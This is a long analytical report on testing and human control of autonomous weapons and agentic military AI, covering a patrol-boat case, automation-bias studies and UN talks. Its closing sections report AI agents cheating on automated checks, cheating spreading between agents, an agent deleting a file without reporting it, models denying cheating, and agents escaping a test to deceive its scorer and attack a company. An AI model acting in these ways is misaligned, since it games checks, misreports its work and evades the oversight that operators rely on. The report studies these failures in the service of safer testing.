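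In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If that is right, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The improvement is large enough that it is plausibly real even if the exact figures are wrong. But the figures do not come from a controlled comparison, and units may save their guided drones for clearer targets or give them to better pilots.

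The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Jamming brings down 40 before their pilots can select a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The manufacturer can honestly advertise a hit rate of 75%, even though only 45% of the drones launched hit their targets.

In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The announcement concerns deliveries and is not evidence of how well the kits work. Ukrainian drone units can earn points toward equipment by submitting video of successful strikes. The videos are strong evidence that particular strikes happened, but the units have little reason to submit their misses.

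There is much less evidence of machines choosing their own targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Investigators can tell from wreckage whether a drone carried a camera and a powerful processor, but not how often its software picked a tank rather than a tractor. Ukraine is also at war with Russia, so its account deserves the same caution as a manufacturer's.

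None of this evidence transfers easily to the patrol boat's zone function. A high hit rate shows that software can follow a vehicle a pilot has chosen, but the boat has to decide whether an unfamiliar vessel is an enemy. A guidance trial does not test that decision, because an accurate strike on a civilian van would still count as a hit.

### Unreported failures and uneventful days

Armed forces have good reason to keep test results secret. If the navy published the angle from which its boat fails to recognise an attacker, attackers would use it. But secrecy also gives outsiders a distorted picture, because good news is released more often than bad. The Air Force announced that its jet had flown safely against a human pilot but did not say whether it won. The public learned of the drone boat collision only because Reuters obtained the videos.

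Selective publication can make a poor product look good without anyone lying. Suppose 20 companies sell guidance systems that each hit half the time, and each company runs 20 trials. There is about a 70% chance that at least one company will score 14 or more hits by luck. If only that company publishes its result, buyers will see a hit rate of 70% or higher. A navy can protect itself by requiring companies to register each series of trials before it begins and to hand over every result, including those from abandoned series.

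Accident records have a different bias, because an inquiry collects radar tracks, radio recordings and testimony about the day a weapon killed someone, and hardly anyone keeps similar records of days without an accident. Investigators can therefore see that an operator accepted a false warning but not how often operators had rejected one. If the Patriot crews had rejected 50 false warnings before accepting the fatal ones, the fix might be to the computer. If they had accepted every warning, their training would need attention too.

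The patrol boat should therefore keep the same data whether or not an encounter ends in an attack. For each vessel that enters the zone, the boat's log should record what the sensors detected, how the software classified the vessel, whether the monitor intervened and what the operator did. If the boat attacked a vessel by mistake, investigators could compare that vessel with hundreds that the boat let pass. The boat should send the log ashore after every patrol so that the records are not lost if it later sinks.

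## Human control rules and experiments with operators

An operator ashore has to approve each target the patrol boat recommends, but nobody approves targets inside the declared zone once the commander has drawn its boundary. US policy can accommodate both arrangements, because the Department of Defense requires only that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Red Cross and many governments want a stricter, binding rule, but neither they nor the US has proposed a number that a tester could check.

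### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The US standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force will use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is broader than manual control of the weapon, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who studies the harbour traffic, closes a stretch of water and orders an autonomous boat to guard it for two hours has exercised judgment in this sense, even if the boat picks its own target 90 minutes later.

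The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Just Security lists some of the factors: what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage, where it operates and how it might fail. Some flexibility is unavoidable because nobody has time to deliberate when a missile is seconds from the ship. But a programme can call almost any arrangement appropriate unless someone sets the level for that weapon in advance.

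The supporting duties are firmer. The operator's display must clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have learned the weapon's capabilities and tactics. They must also periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

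Before the services field a weapon in the upper tier, three top officials must also verify that its displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. A navy could try to meet this condition by pointing to a stop button and a training certificate, but these establish only that the operator had an opportunity to use judgment. It could instead show ordinary operators a mixture of attackers and fishing boats on the display and count how many of each they approve. The directive does not specify which method to use.

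Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a January Pentagon AI memo had "apparently" removed the requirement. The Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy later that month, and an omission from a memo would not by itself repeal a directive. The White House order for a revised directive set a 90-day deadline, which expired in early September, and requires a new review every year. The requirement could therefore change several times during the five years a navy might take to develop a boat. A defence bill in Congress would write human judgment into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not detail what that judgment would look like.

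### The case for meaningful human control

Critics of the US standard usually ask for "meaningful human control". Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others with limits on the type of target, duration, area and number of attacks. It would also restrict their use to situations such as those without civilians present, and require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene.

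The main argument is about responsibility. The law of armed conflict places duties on people and states, and a person can carry out a duty to spare civilians only if they know roughly what the weapon will hit. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told a UN meeting in March that people can be held meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. If the boat kills a fishing crew an hour after the commander declared the zone, the commander can say that nobody could have foreseen the deaths, and the operator can say that they were not consulted.

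Defenders of the US approach can reply that the commander is responsible for declaring the zone. That reply is fair if the commander had good information about the traffic and the boat's error rate. It is much weaker if the navy never measured the error rate, because the commander then accepted a risk of unknown size.

US policy and the ICRC's position both accept limits of time and place as a form of control, but they differ on the patrol boat's zone function. US policy would allow it if it passed senior review. The ICRC's limits would probably rule it out, because the attacking boats carry people and an ordinary speedboat is not a military object by nature. Those limits would not restrict the recommendation function, provided that the operator really decides.

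Other governments mix the two vocabularies. The British defence ministry uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" too. Adopting the critics' phrase would not help a tester much. Just Security considers it as ambiguous as the American one, and an official would still have to decide how many wrong targets an operator may approve before the control stops being meaningful.

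### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", left open whether a person could exercise such control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the chair asked delegates this question. Declaring a zone might count as control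 if indirect control is allowed, but otherwise the patrol boat's zone function would fail the test however carefully the commander drew the boundary.

The group never settled the point. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Turkey said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Governments with very different views of a commander's duties to bystanders could therefore accept the same wording.

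The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

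The text was weakened during the last night of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes a draft from about two in the morning that called for states to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

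On 21 November, the members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and agreed to decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A navy that fields an armed boat before 2029 will therefore probably not have an internationally agreed test of human control under this treaty, though the existing law of armed conflict will still apply.

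### The revised US targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, dates Bloomberg's story to 25 June and notes that the department has not released the new version.

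SoftwareSeni interprets the change to mean that people would monitor and could veto strikes started by AI, rather than starting strikes themselves. This interpretation goes further than Amoussou's summary, and outsiders cannot check it while the doctrine remains unpublished. Doctrine guides staffs and commanders but does not replace Directive 3000.09, which governs what a weapon must allow its operators to do.

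If the operator on the patrol boat is distracted, confused or cut off, a gun that needs consent will not fire, but one that the operator can only veto can still fire. The software, screen and sailor could be identical in both cases. Under the directive, the veto version would also count as an autonomous weapon.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without checking it enough. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when the boat's operator overlooks an attacker. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the operator approves fire on a trawler.

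In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. They made these errors with the correct information in front of them, so adding a radar screen to an operator's desk would not guarantee that the operator checks it.

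Training does not seem to prevent the problem seen in students. A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested professional airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down a healthy engine even though other instruments showed no fire.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest study in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent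 also affected the results.

This is a concern for a navy planning a two-day familiarisation course, which might move operators from mild suspicion of AI into the group that relies on it too much. The study compared different people at a single point in time, so it does not show that a course would have that effect. Its participants were also members of the public, who did not face an enemy or the risk of court martial. The navy could check for the effect at little cost by testing its own operators before and after the course.

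In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants looked at briefly displayed images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. As a hypothetical example of how this affects accuracy, if an operator is right 70% of the time unaided, a random adviser disagrees with half of all decisions, and the operator gives way to 60% of those objections, the operator reverses 30% of decisions, right and wrong alike, and ends up right only 58% of the time.

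Making software more reliable can make its remaining errors more dangerous. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a simulated task of matching targets to weapons, with aids of two levels of reliability. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. When the more reliable aids were wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. That difference disappeared with the less reliable aids, perhaps because participants had learned to check them. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that an operator will catch the same share of errors after each software upgrade.

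### Measuring trust in the cockpit

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, whose software later flew the X-62A, tried to measure trust through behaviour. In 2021 researchers fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded a pilot's physiological responses and where the pilot looked. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the software's commands, so the aircraft appeared to be under AI control. The pilot in the back seat had a battle-management task on a screen while the aircraft manoeuvred. The researchers judged this pilot's trust to be lower the more often the pilot glanced outside to check on the aircraft and the less time the pilot spent on the screen.

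How often a pilot looks up from the screen to check the software's flying is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, because people may report confidence in a system that they keep checking. DARPA's early public descriptions of the work did not include effect sizes, however, and the measure does not show whether the trust is warranted. A pilot who never looks up might be well calibrated or dangerously complacent. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the quality of the flying without warning and see whether the pilot looks up more often when the software gets worse.

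The patrol boat's testers could do the same with the camera. If operators check the separate radar picture for 60% of recommendations in clear weather, and still for 60% when fog has doubled the boat's error rate, their trust has not adjusted to the boat's performance. The navy should assess whether the checking rate rises and falls with the error rate, and whether operators who check then make better decisions, rather than reward a high or low rate in itself.

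### A control requirement for the patrol boat

These experiments suggest a way to make human control testable. The navy can measure the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject within the time available. Call that share k. If N civilian vessels come within the boat's view and the boat wrongly recommends a fraction q of them, the expected number of mistaken approvals is

M = N × q × (1 − k)

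The specification already limits q to 1 in 50. Suppose the navy arms the gun for recommended targets on 30 days a year and will accept an average of one mistaken attack in ten years, as it does for the zone function.

| Over ten years | Open water | Closed water |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vessels | 60,000 | 600 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1,200 | 12 |
| Mistaken approvals if operators reject 35%, like the students in 1999 | 780 | 7.8 |
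| Mistaken approvals if operators reject 95% | 60 | 0.6 |
| Share operators must reject to average one mistake | 99.9% | 92% |

In open water, the operator cannot make up for the software's errors. The experiments described here give no reason to expect a person to catch 1,199 out of 1,200 wrong recommendations, so the navy would have to improve the recogniser or close the water. In closed water, catching 92% is demanding but may be possible.

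The attacker's speed determines how long the operator has to decide. The boat should recommend an attacker by the time it is 2 kilometres from the supply ship, and the gun should stop it before it comes within 300 metres. At 40 knots, an attacker covers those 1,700 metres in about 83 seconds. If the radio and display take 10 seconds and the gun needs 40 to aim, fire and take effect, the operator has about 33 seconds to decide. At 25 knots, the operator would have about 82 seconds. A test that allows two minutes for each decision would therefore not measure how well operators decide in the time available.

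Rejecting wrong recommendations is not enough by itself, because an operator who has fallen asleep never approves a trawler. The navy also needs a minimum for correct recommendations, which gives a requirement in two parts:

- Within 30 seconds, operators reject at least 92% of wrong recommendations.
- Within 30 seconds, operators approve at least 90% of correct ones.

If the boat recommends firing on 95% of attackers in time and operators approve 90% of those recommendations, the gun receives permission to fire on about 86% of attackers.

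At the 90% confidence that the navy chose for this function, operators would have to reject 27 wrong recommendations in a row, or 45 out of 46, and approve 22 correct ones in a row. The navy should run separate trials by day and at dusk, as it does for the boat itself. This is a small test compared with the thousands of trials that the zone function needs, and the navy can run it ashore with recorded sensor data and no gun.

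The test should spread its trials over many operators. If one operator in ten approves whatever the boat recommends, a test with three operators has a 73% chance of including no such operator, while a test with 27 has about a 6% chance. Choosing the three best sailors on the base would make the result even more misleading.

The mixture of right and wrong recommendations also affects the result. In quiet closed water, the boat might meet three real attackers and produce 12 wrong recommendations in ten years. Operators would learn that most recommendations are wrong and might dismiss a real attack. In a week of heavy fighting, nearly every recommendation might be right, and operators could stop checking. Testers should try both mixtures, with long uneventful stretches in between, and should not tell operators how many errors to expect.

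A comparison group of operators who get no recommendation would show how many of the mistakes the boat's recommendations cause. If operators fire on 2% of trawlers without a recommendation and on 20% when the boat wrongly recommends firing, the recommendation accounts for 18 percentage points. If both figures are 20%, the problem is the picture operators see or their training, and a warning about automation bias would not help.

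The navy could use the same trials to limit how many boats one operator may supervise. If a careful decision takes 20 seconds and two boats make recommendations at once, the operator makes the second decision 40 seconds after the alerts, which is too late against a 40-knot attacker. Testers could raise the number of simultaneous recommendations until operators fail either part of the requirement.

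After fielding, supervisors can keep testing operators by inserting recorded false targets during watches, much as airport security services project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to test their staff. The gun must be physically locked during these tests, because a mistake could otherwise cause the accident that the testing is meant to prevent.

### Does approval become a formality at machine speed?

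Critics argue that human approval becomes less meaningful as machines get faster, because software produces recommendations faster than people can examine them. An operator who pauses delays everyone else and may let an attacker through, while one who approves is usually right. After enough correct recommendations, they argue, operators approve new ones without examining them, and the force keeps a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised the concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September.

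There is evidence that military AI can produce output faster than people can check it. According to Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before developers added large language models and about 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). Five thousand a day is about one every 17 seconds. Manson described the ability to cross-check as quietly eroding. In a 2025 Air Force experiment on battle management, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 possible solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to review them.

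In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought a person could be involved in every machine decision, according to The Washington Times (2024). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people will be unable to keep up with the data and tempo of future uncrewed warfare, and that regulators should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Otherwise, a program that chooses targets for a hundred simple drones could escape the scrutiny that an armed boat with the same software receives. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* is more cautious about the shift toward machine decisions, warning of "technology driving human decision-making rather than enabling it".

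These figures do not prove that human approval must be a formality. A platform may process a target without sending it to anyone for a strike decision. The software also does not determine how many people check targets. Giving each of 5,000 targets a day ten minutes of one person's attention would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could staff that, but one with ten analysts could not, and it should either approve fewer targets or admit that it is not checking them.

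One reply to the critics is that the commander can make the decision earlier, by setting the zone, the duration and the type of target, and the boat then acts within those limits. This suits fast attacks, and the limits are easy to measure. Suppose two civilian vessels stray into the closed zone each day, at random times, and the boat fires on 1 in 600 of them. A 12-hour authorisation carries a risk of about 1 in 600 that the boat will attack a civilian vessel. A 30-minute authorisation carries a risk of about 1 in 14,400, and the commander can check the radar picture before renewing it.

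A decision made in advance can also become outdated. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters during the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives, leaving it unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby. Similarly, the patrol boat's commander might close the zone at noon, and a storm might drive the fishing fleet into it at one o'clock. The navy should therefore end an authorisation automatically when traffic or weather leaves the stated limits, and test whether commanders understand what they are authorising. Testers could show them 20 recorded approaches and ask which vessels the boat would attack. A commander who got six wrong would have misunderstood the authorisation.

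Another response is to allow more time for the decision, which is often possible, though not against a missile. A building on a target list will usually still be there in an hour, so the pressure to approve it in seconds comes mostly from the force's own working methods. For the patrol boat, recognising attackers one kilometre further out would give the operator about 49 more seconds at 40 knots, more than doubling the time for the decision. A longer-range camera might therefore improve human control more than a new policy would. Delay also carries risks, because an enemy can exploit a force that always waits, and a supply ship's crew may die while an operator deliberates.

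Better displays are a third option, and the experimental evidence for them is encouraging. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had 30 people manage several uncrewed vehicles with a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission and was wrong about its first choice three times in eight. When the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, participants performed better without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. The missions were simulated, and the frequent errors probably kept people alert, so the benefit may be smaller when the software is wrong only once a month.

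Designers sometimes propose that operators record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did that and still deferred to the machine most of the time when it disagreed. A stronger rule would keep the gun locked whenever the two judgments differ, until a second person has checked. This would protect fishing crews from an operator who defers to the software, but the second check could easily use up the 33 seconds.

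If operators fail the control requirement even with the best display and training the navy can provide, the navy should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. The boat's recommendations would then need the same level of rigour as a function that fires by itself, and the limit of 1 in 50 on wrong recommendations would be far too lax.

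## Reviews of test practice for learning and agentic systems

The patrol boat has three fixed functions, and its testers know in advance what each should do. They know much less in advance about what an agentic system should do, because it is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and information, and keeps memory. Suppose the navy adds an agentic planner ashore that reads intelligence reports, radar tracks and ferry timetables, and advises the commander where to declare a zone and for how long. The planner fires no weapons, but if the commander follows its advice and declares a zone across the fishing fleet's route home, the boat will meet far more civilian vessels than its tests assumed.

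The United States is building something similar on a much larger scale. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network does not itself select or strike targets. The department promised both "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and "aggressive timelines". The main contractors include Palantir, which already supplies the Maven targeting platform.

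In August 2026, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing test methods can justify in a system like Agent Network, their opening example.

### How the review worked

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents about testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly directives, frameworks and advisory reports from American, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 practices, each a distinct test activity described in enough detail to show what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion.

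They then worked out what each method takes for granted about the system under test. For example, engineers who repeat old tests after each software release assume that only a new release changes the system's behaviour. The researchers kept an assumption only if a method's description stated or directly implied it, which left eight. They compared these with seven properties of agentic systems, such as persistent memory and delegation to other agents. Finally, they looked for better methods in AI research and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

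This method can show what public guidance assumes, but not how often real tests have misled anyone. Richard and colleagues ran no tests and inferred most of the problems from descriptions of the systems and methods. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

### Eight assumptions in four clusters

| Cluster | Established methods assume that | An agentic system may |
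|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Put together new sequences of actions as it runs |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | Choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms are fixed before deployment | Gain tools and subagents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Carry an early variation into every later step |
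| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Change through its memory, with the same software |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Take its inputs from other agents' improvised messages |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | Act too fast, or change too much, for the operator to follow |

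The researchers illustrate each cluster with a hypothetical failure. In the example for specifiability, a system that allocates forces proposes two moves: transferring a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, removing the unit screening it. A standard method puts both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and tests one of them, so if testers happen to pick the maintenance unit, they learn nothing about the move that could get people killed.

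Suppose that, for stability, a system carries its picture of the ships at sea from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. If it guesses on Monday that a silent trawler is hostile, by Thursday the officer on watch sees a hostile trawler on the screen and cannot tell that this began as a guess. Because nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test.

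In one example of a composability failure, a planning system assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each subagent returns a sound plan and passes its own test, but the combined plan fails because the three plans assume different force positions and timetables.

This cluster now has experimental support. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models to see whether cheating on automated checks would spread. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone would have revealed little of this cheating.

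Supervisability is a concern for the force-allocation system because it issues recommendations as fast as units change status, regardless of how many officers are available to review them. Officers have the least time for review when the fighting is heaviest. If they approve nearly everything, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording each rejection and the reason for it. These records would be most useful if false recommendations were also inserted as tests, as proposed for the patrol boat, because a lack of rejections would then suggest that officers were not checking.

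### Why the argument fails before the evidence does

Richard and colleagues find the weakness in the argument that connects an assurance case's evidence to its claims. Suppose the zone planner goes through 500 exercises without placing a zone across a ferry route. The logs are accurate, and the claim that the planner avoids ferry routes is sensible. The argument connecting the logs to the claim is that the planner in service will be like the planner in the exercises. By its third month in service, however, the planner has stored notes from thousands of reports, gained a weather tool and begun to consult a second agent.

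More exercises would not fix this, because they would tighten the limit on the error rate only for the version of the planner that was tested. A programme could therefore meet every procedural testing requirement and still have little reason to expect the planner to behave the same way in service.

Argument and evidence cannot always be separated. If the planner consults different sources in fog than in clear weather, testers cannot easily tell whether the fog or the sources caused a bad recommendation, so the evidence itself is hard to interpret. The diagnosis is still useful because it directs effort towards showing that the tested and fielded systems match, which programmes can easily neglect while they count trials.

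### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agentic system is trustworthy. They instead propose ten narrower claims, each of which a programme might be able to support as the methods mature.

| Claim | Methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Specifiability** | | |
| 1. The system works in a stated role and context | Declare the conditions and sample scenarios from them | An enemy can create conditions nobody declared |
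| 2. Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its result looks fine | Check every recorded step, with rules or an AI judge | AI judges make mistakes and can be manipulated |
| 3. Software checks critical actions against rules before they take effect | Put a checker between the agent and its tools | A broad mission goal is too vague to check |
| **Stability** | | |
| 4. Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeat identical runs, then monitor behaviour in service | Averages can hide instability in particular tasks |
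| 5. Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Keep detailed logs, replay runs and alter items in memory | Logs show what was involved, not what caused the change |
| 6. A correction reaches everything that depends on the error in time | Record where each item came from, then repair its effects | Other agents may act on old copies first |
| **Composability** | | |
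| 7. Testers can measure and explain how the team differs from its parts | Vary the team's structure and attack the team as a whole | Combinations multiply, and no common protocol is public |
| 8. Testers can observe and probe the messages between agents | Corrupt messages on purpose and require structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
| 9. Testers can trace a failure and measure how it spreads | Insert known faults where one agent hands work to another | Checks can miss well-formed messages with wrong content |
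| 10. Testers can detect new abilities or goals that arise in the team | Monitor the team for gradual changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The first claim amounts to an operating envelope for an agent, an idea already used for self-driving cars. For the zone planner, the envelope might be one harbour, a supply ship at anchor, and zones lasting no more than two hours. Testers then sample scenarios within those limits and report how much of the declared envelope they covered.

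The second requires testers to judge the whole sequence of actions instead of the final answer. Suppose the planner recommends a sensible zone after reading last month's ferry timetable, which has not changed. A test that grades only the zone would miss the error. A rule that the planner must open the current timetable before proposing a zone would catch it, even if the planner words its reasoning differently on every run.

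Simple rules cannot catch every mistake, so researchers also use a language model to judge the recorded steps. Some of these judges approach human reliability on software tasks, but in the first benchmark annotated by experts, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to choose which runs a person should examine, not to certify a system.

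The third claim, an executable constraint, is a run-time monitor for an agent's use of tools. The planner could draft any zone, but a separate checker would block it from being sent to the boat without the commander's authorisation. Some designs formally verify the policy before deployment, so the checker only has to compare each proposed action with it at run time. A rule such as "Do not send a zone without authorisation" suits this method well, but "Support the commander's intent" does not, because no program can check it.

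The fourth claim depends on measuring how much behaviour varies when nothing has changed. To do this, testers fix the model, tools and starting memory, and repeat the same scenario many times. Suppose the planner recommends the northern zone in 60% of a long series of these runs. A month later, testers repeat the scenario with the memory the planner has built up in service, and it recommends the northern zone in 9 of 20 runs, or 45%. An unchanged planner would choose it that rarely about 13% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the planner has changed. If the planner instead recommends the northern zone in 90 of 200 runs, also 45%, the evidence is much stronger, because an unchanged planner would choose it that rarely less than once in 10,000 times.

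Without this baseline, testers cannot judge a team of agents either. Richard and colleagues cite work in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment is a good reason to test the team as well as its members, although it involved a deliberate attack rather than a military team.

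### What the review leaves unassessed

None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues left it out partly because it concerns the operator and the system together, so testing it requires experiments on people. They also note that nobody can tell whether an operator relies too much on a system until someone has measured how the system behaves. The operator trials proposed for the patrol boat would begin to address this gap. However, their results would apply to a boat with a known pattern of errors, and the planner's pattern may change every month.

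This omission matters a great deal for Agent Network because the official case for the network depends on commanders staying in charge of every decision, which is the assumption with the least support in the review.

The researchers also leave it to the officials who approve fielding to decide how much variation is acceptable. They leave open how large a change in behaviour should trigger retesting or withdrawal from service. Many of the methods they list come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

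### Cheating by general-purpose models

Agents inherit the tendencies of the general-purpose models they run on, and these vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

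Each variant ran five times, and the margins of error are wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test clearly separates a model that cheats in 4% of runs from one that cheats in half of them, but it is much less reliable for ranking the best few models. The scenarios are also not military, so a navy could not use 0.8% as its planner's error rate. The navy should treat a change of model as a major change to the planner, because a supplier that switched to a cheaper model might raise the rate from under 1% to over 60% without changing anything on screen.

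Testers cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute looks for cheating with an automated monitor that reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

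Clear instructions can reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when instructed not to, but the 1,518 runs work out at one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so chance may explain some of those increases. The overall drop is large enough to make a clear instruction worthwhile, but a critical rule also needs a checker that can block the action, because substantial cheating remained.

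Large groups of agents can behave worse than any test of a single agent would suggest. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a closed cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

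### Retesting after a change

Directive 3000.09 already requires programmes to collect data after a weapon's first operational test and to test any further changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. That testing must also identify any new operating state, which the Department of Defense defines as a variable, or a list of variables, that reflects the system's status. Each new or revised state then needs additional tests.

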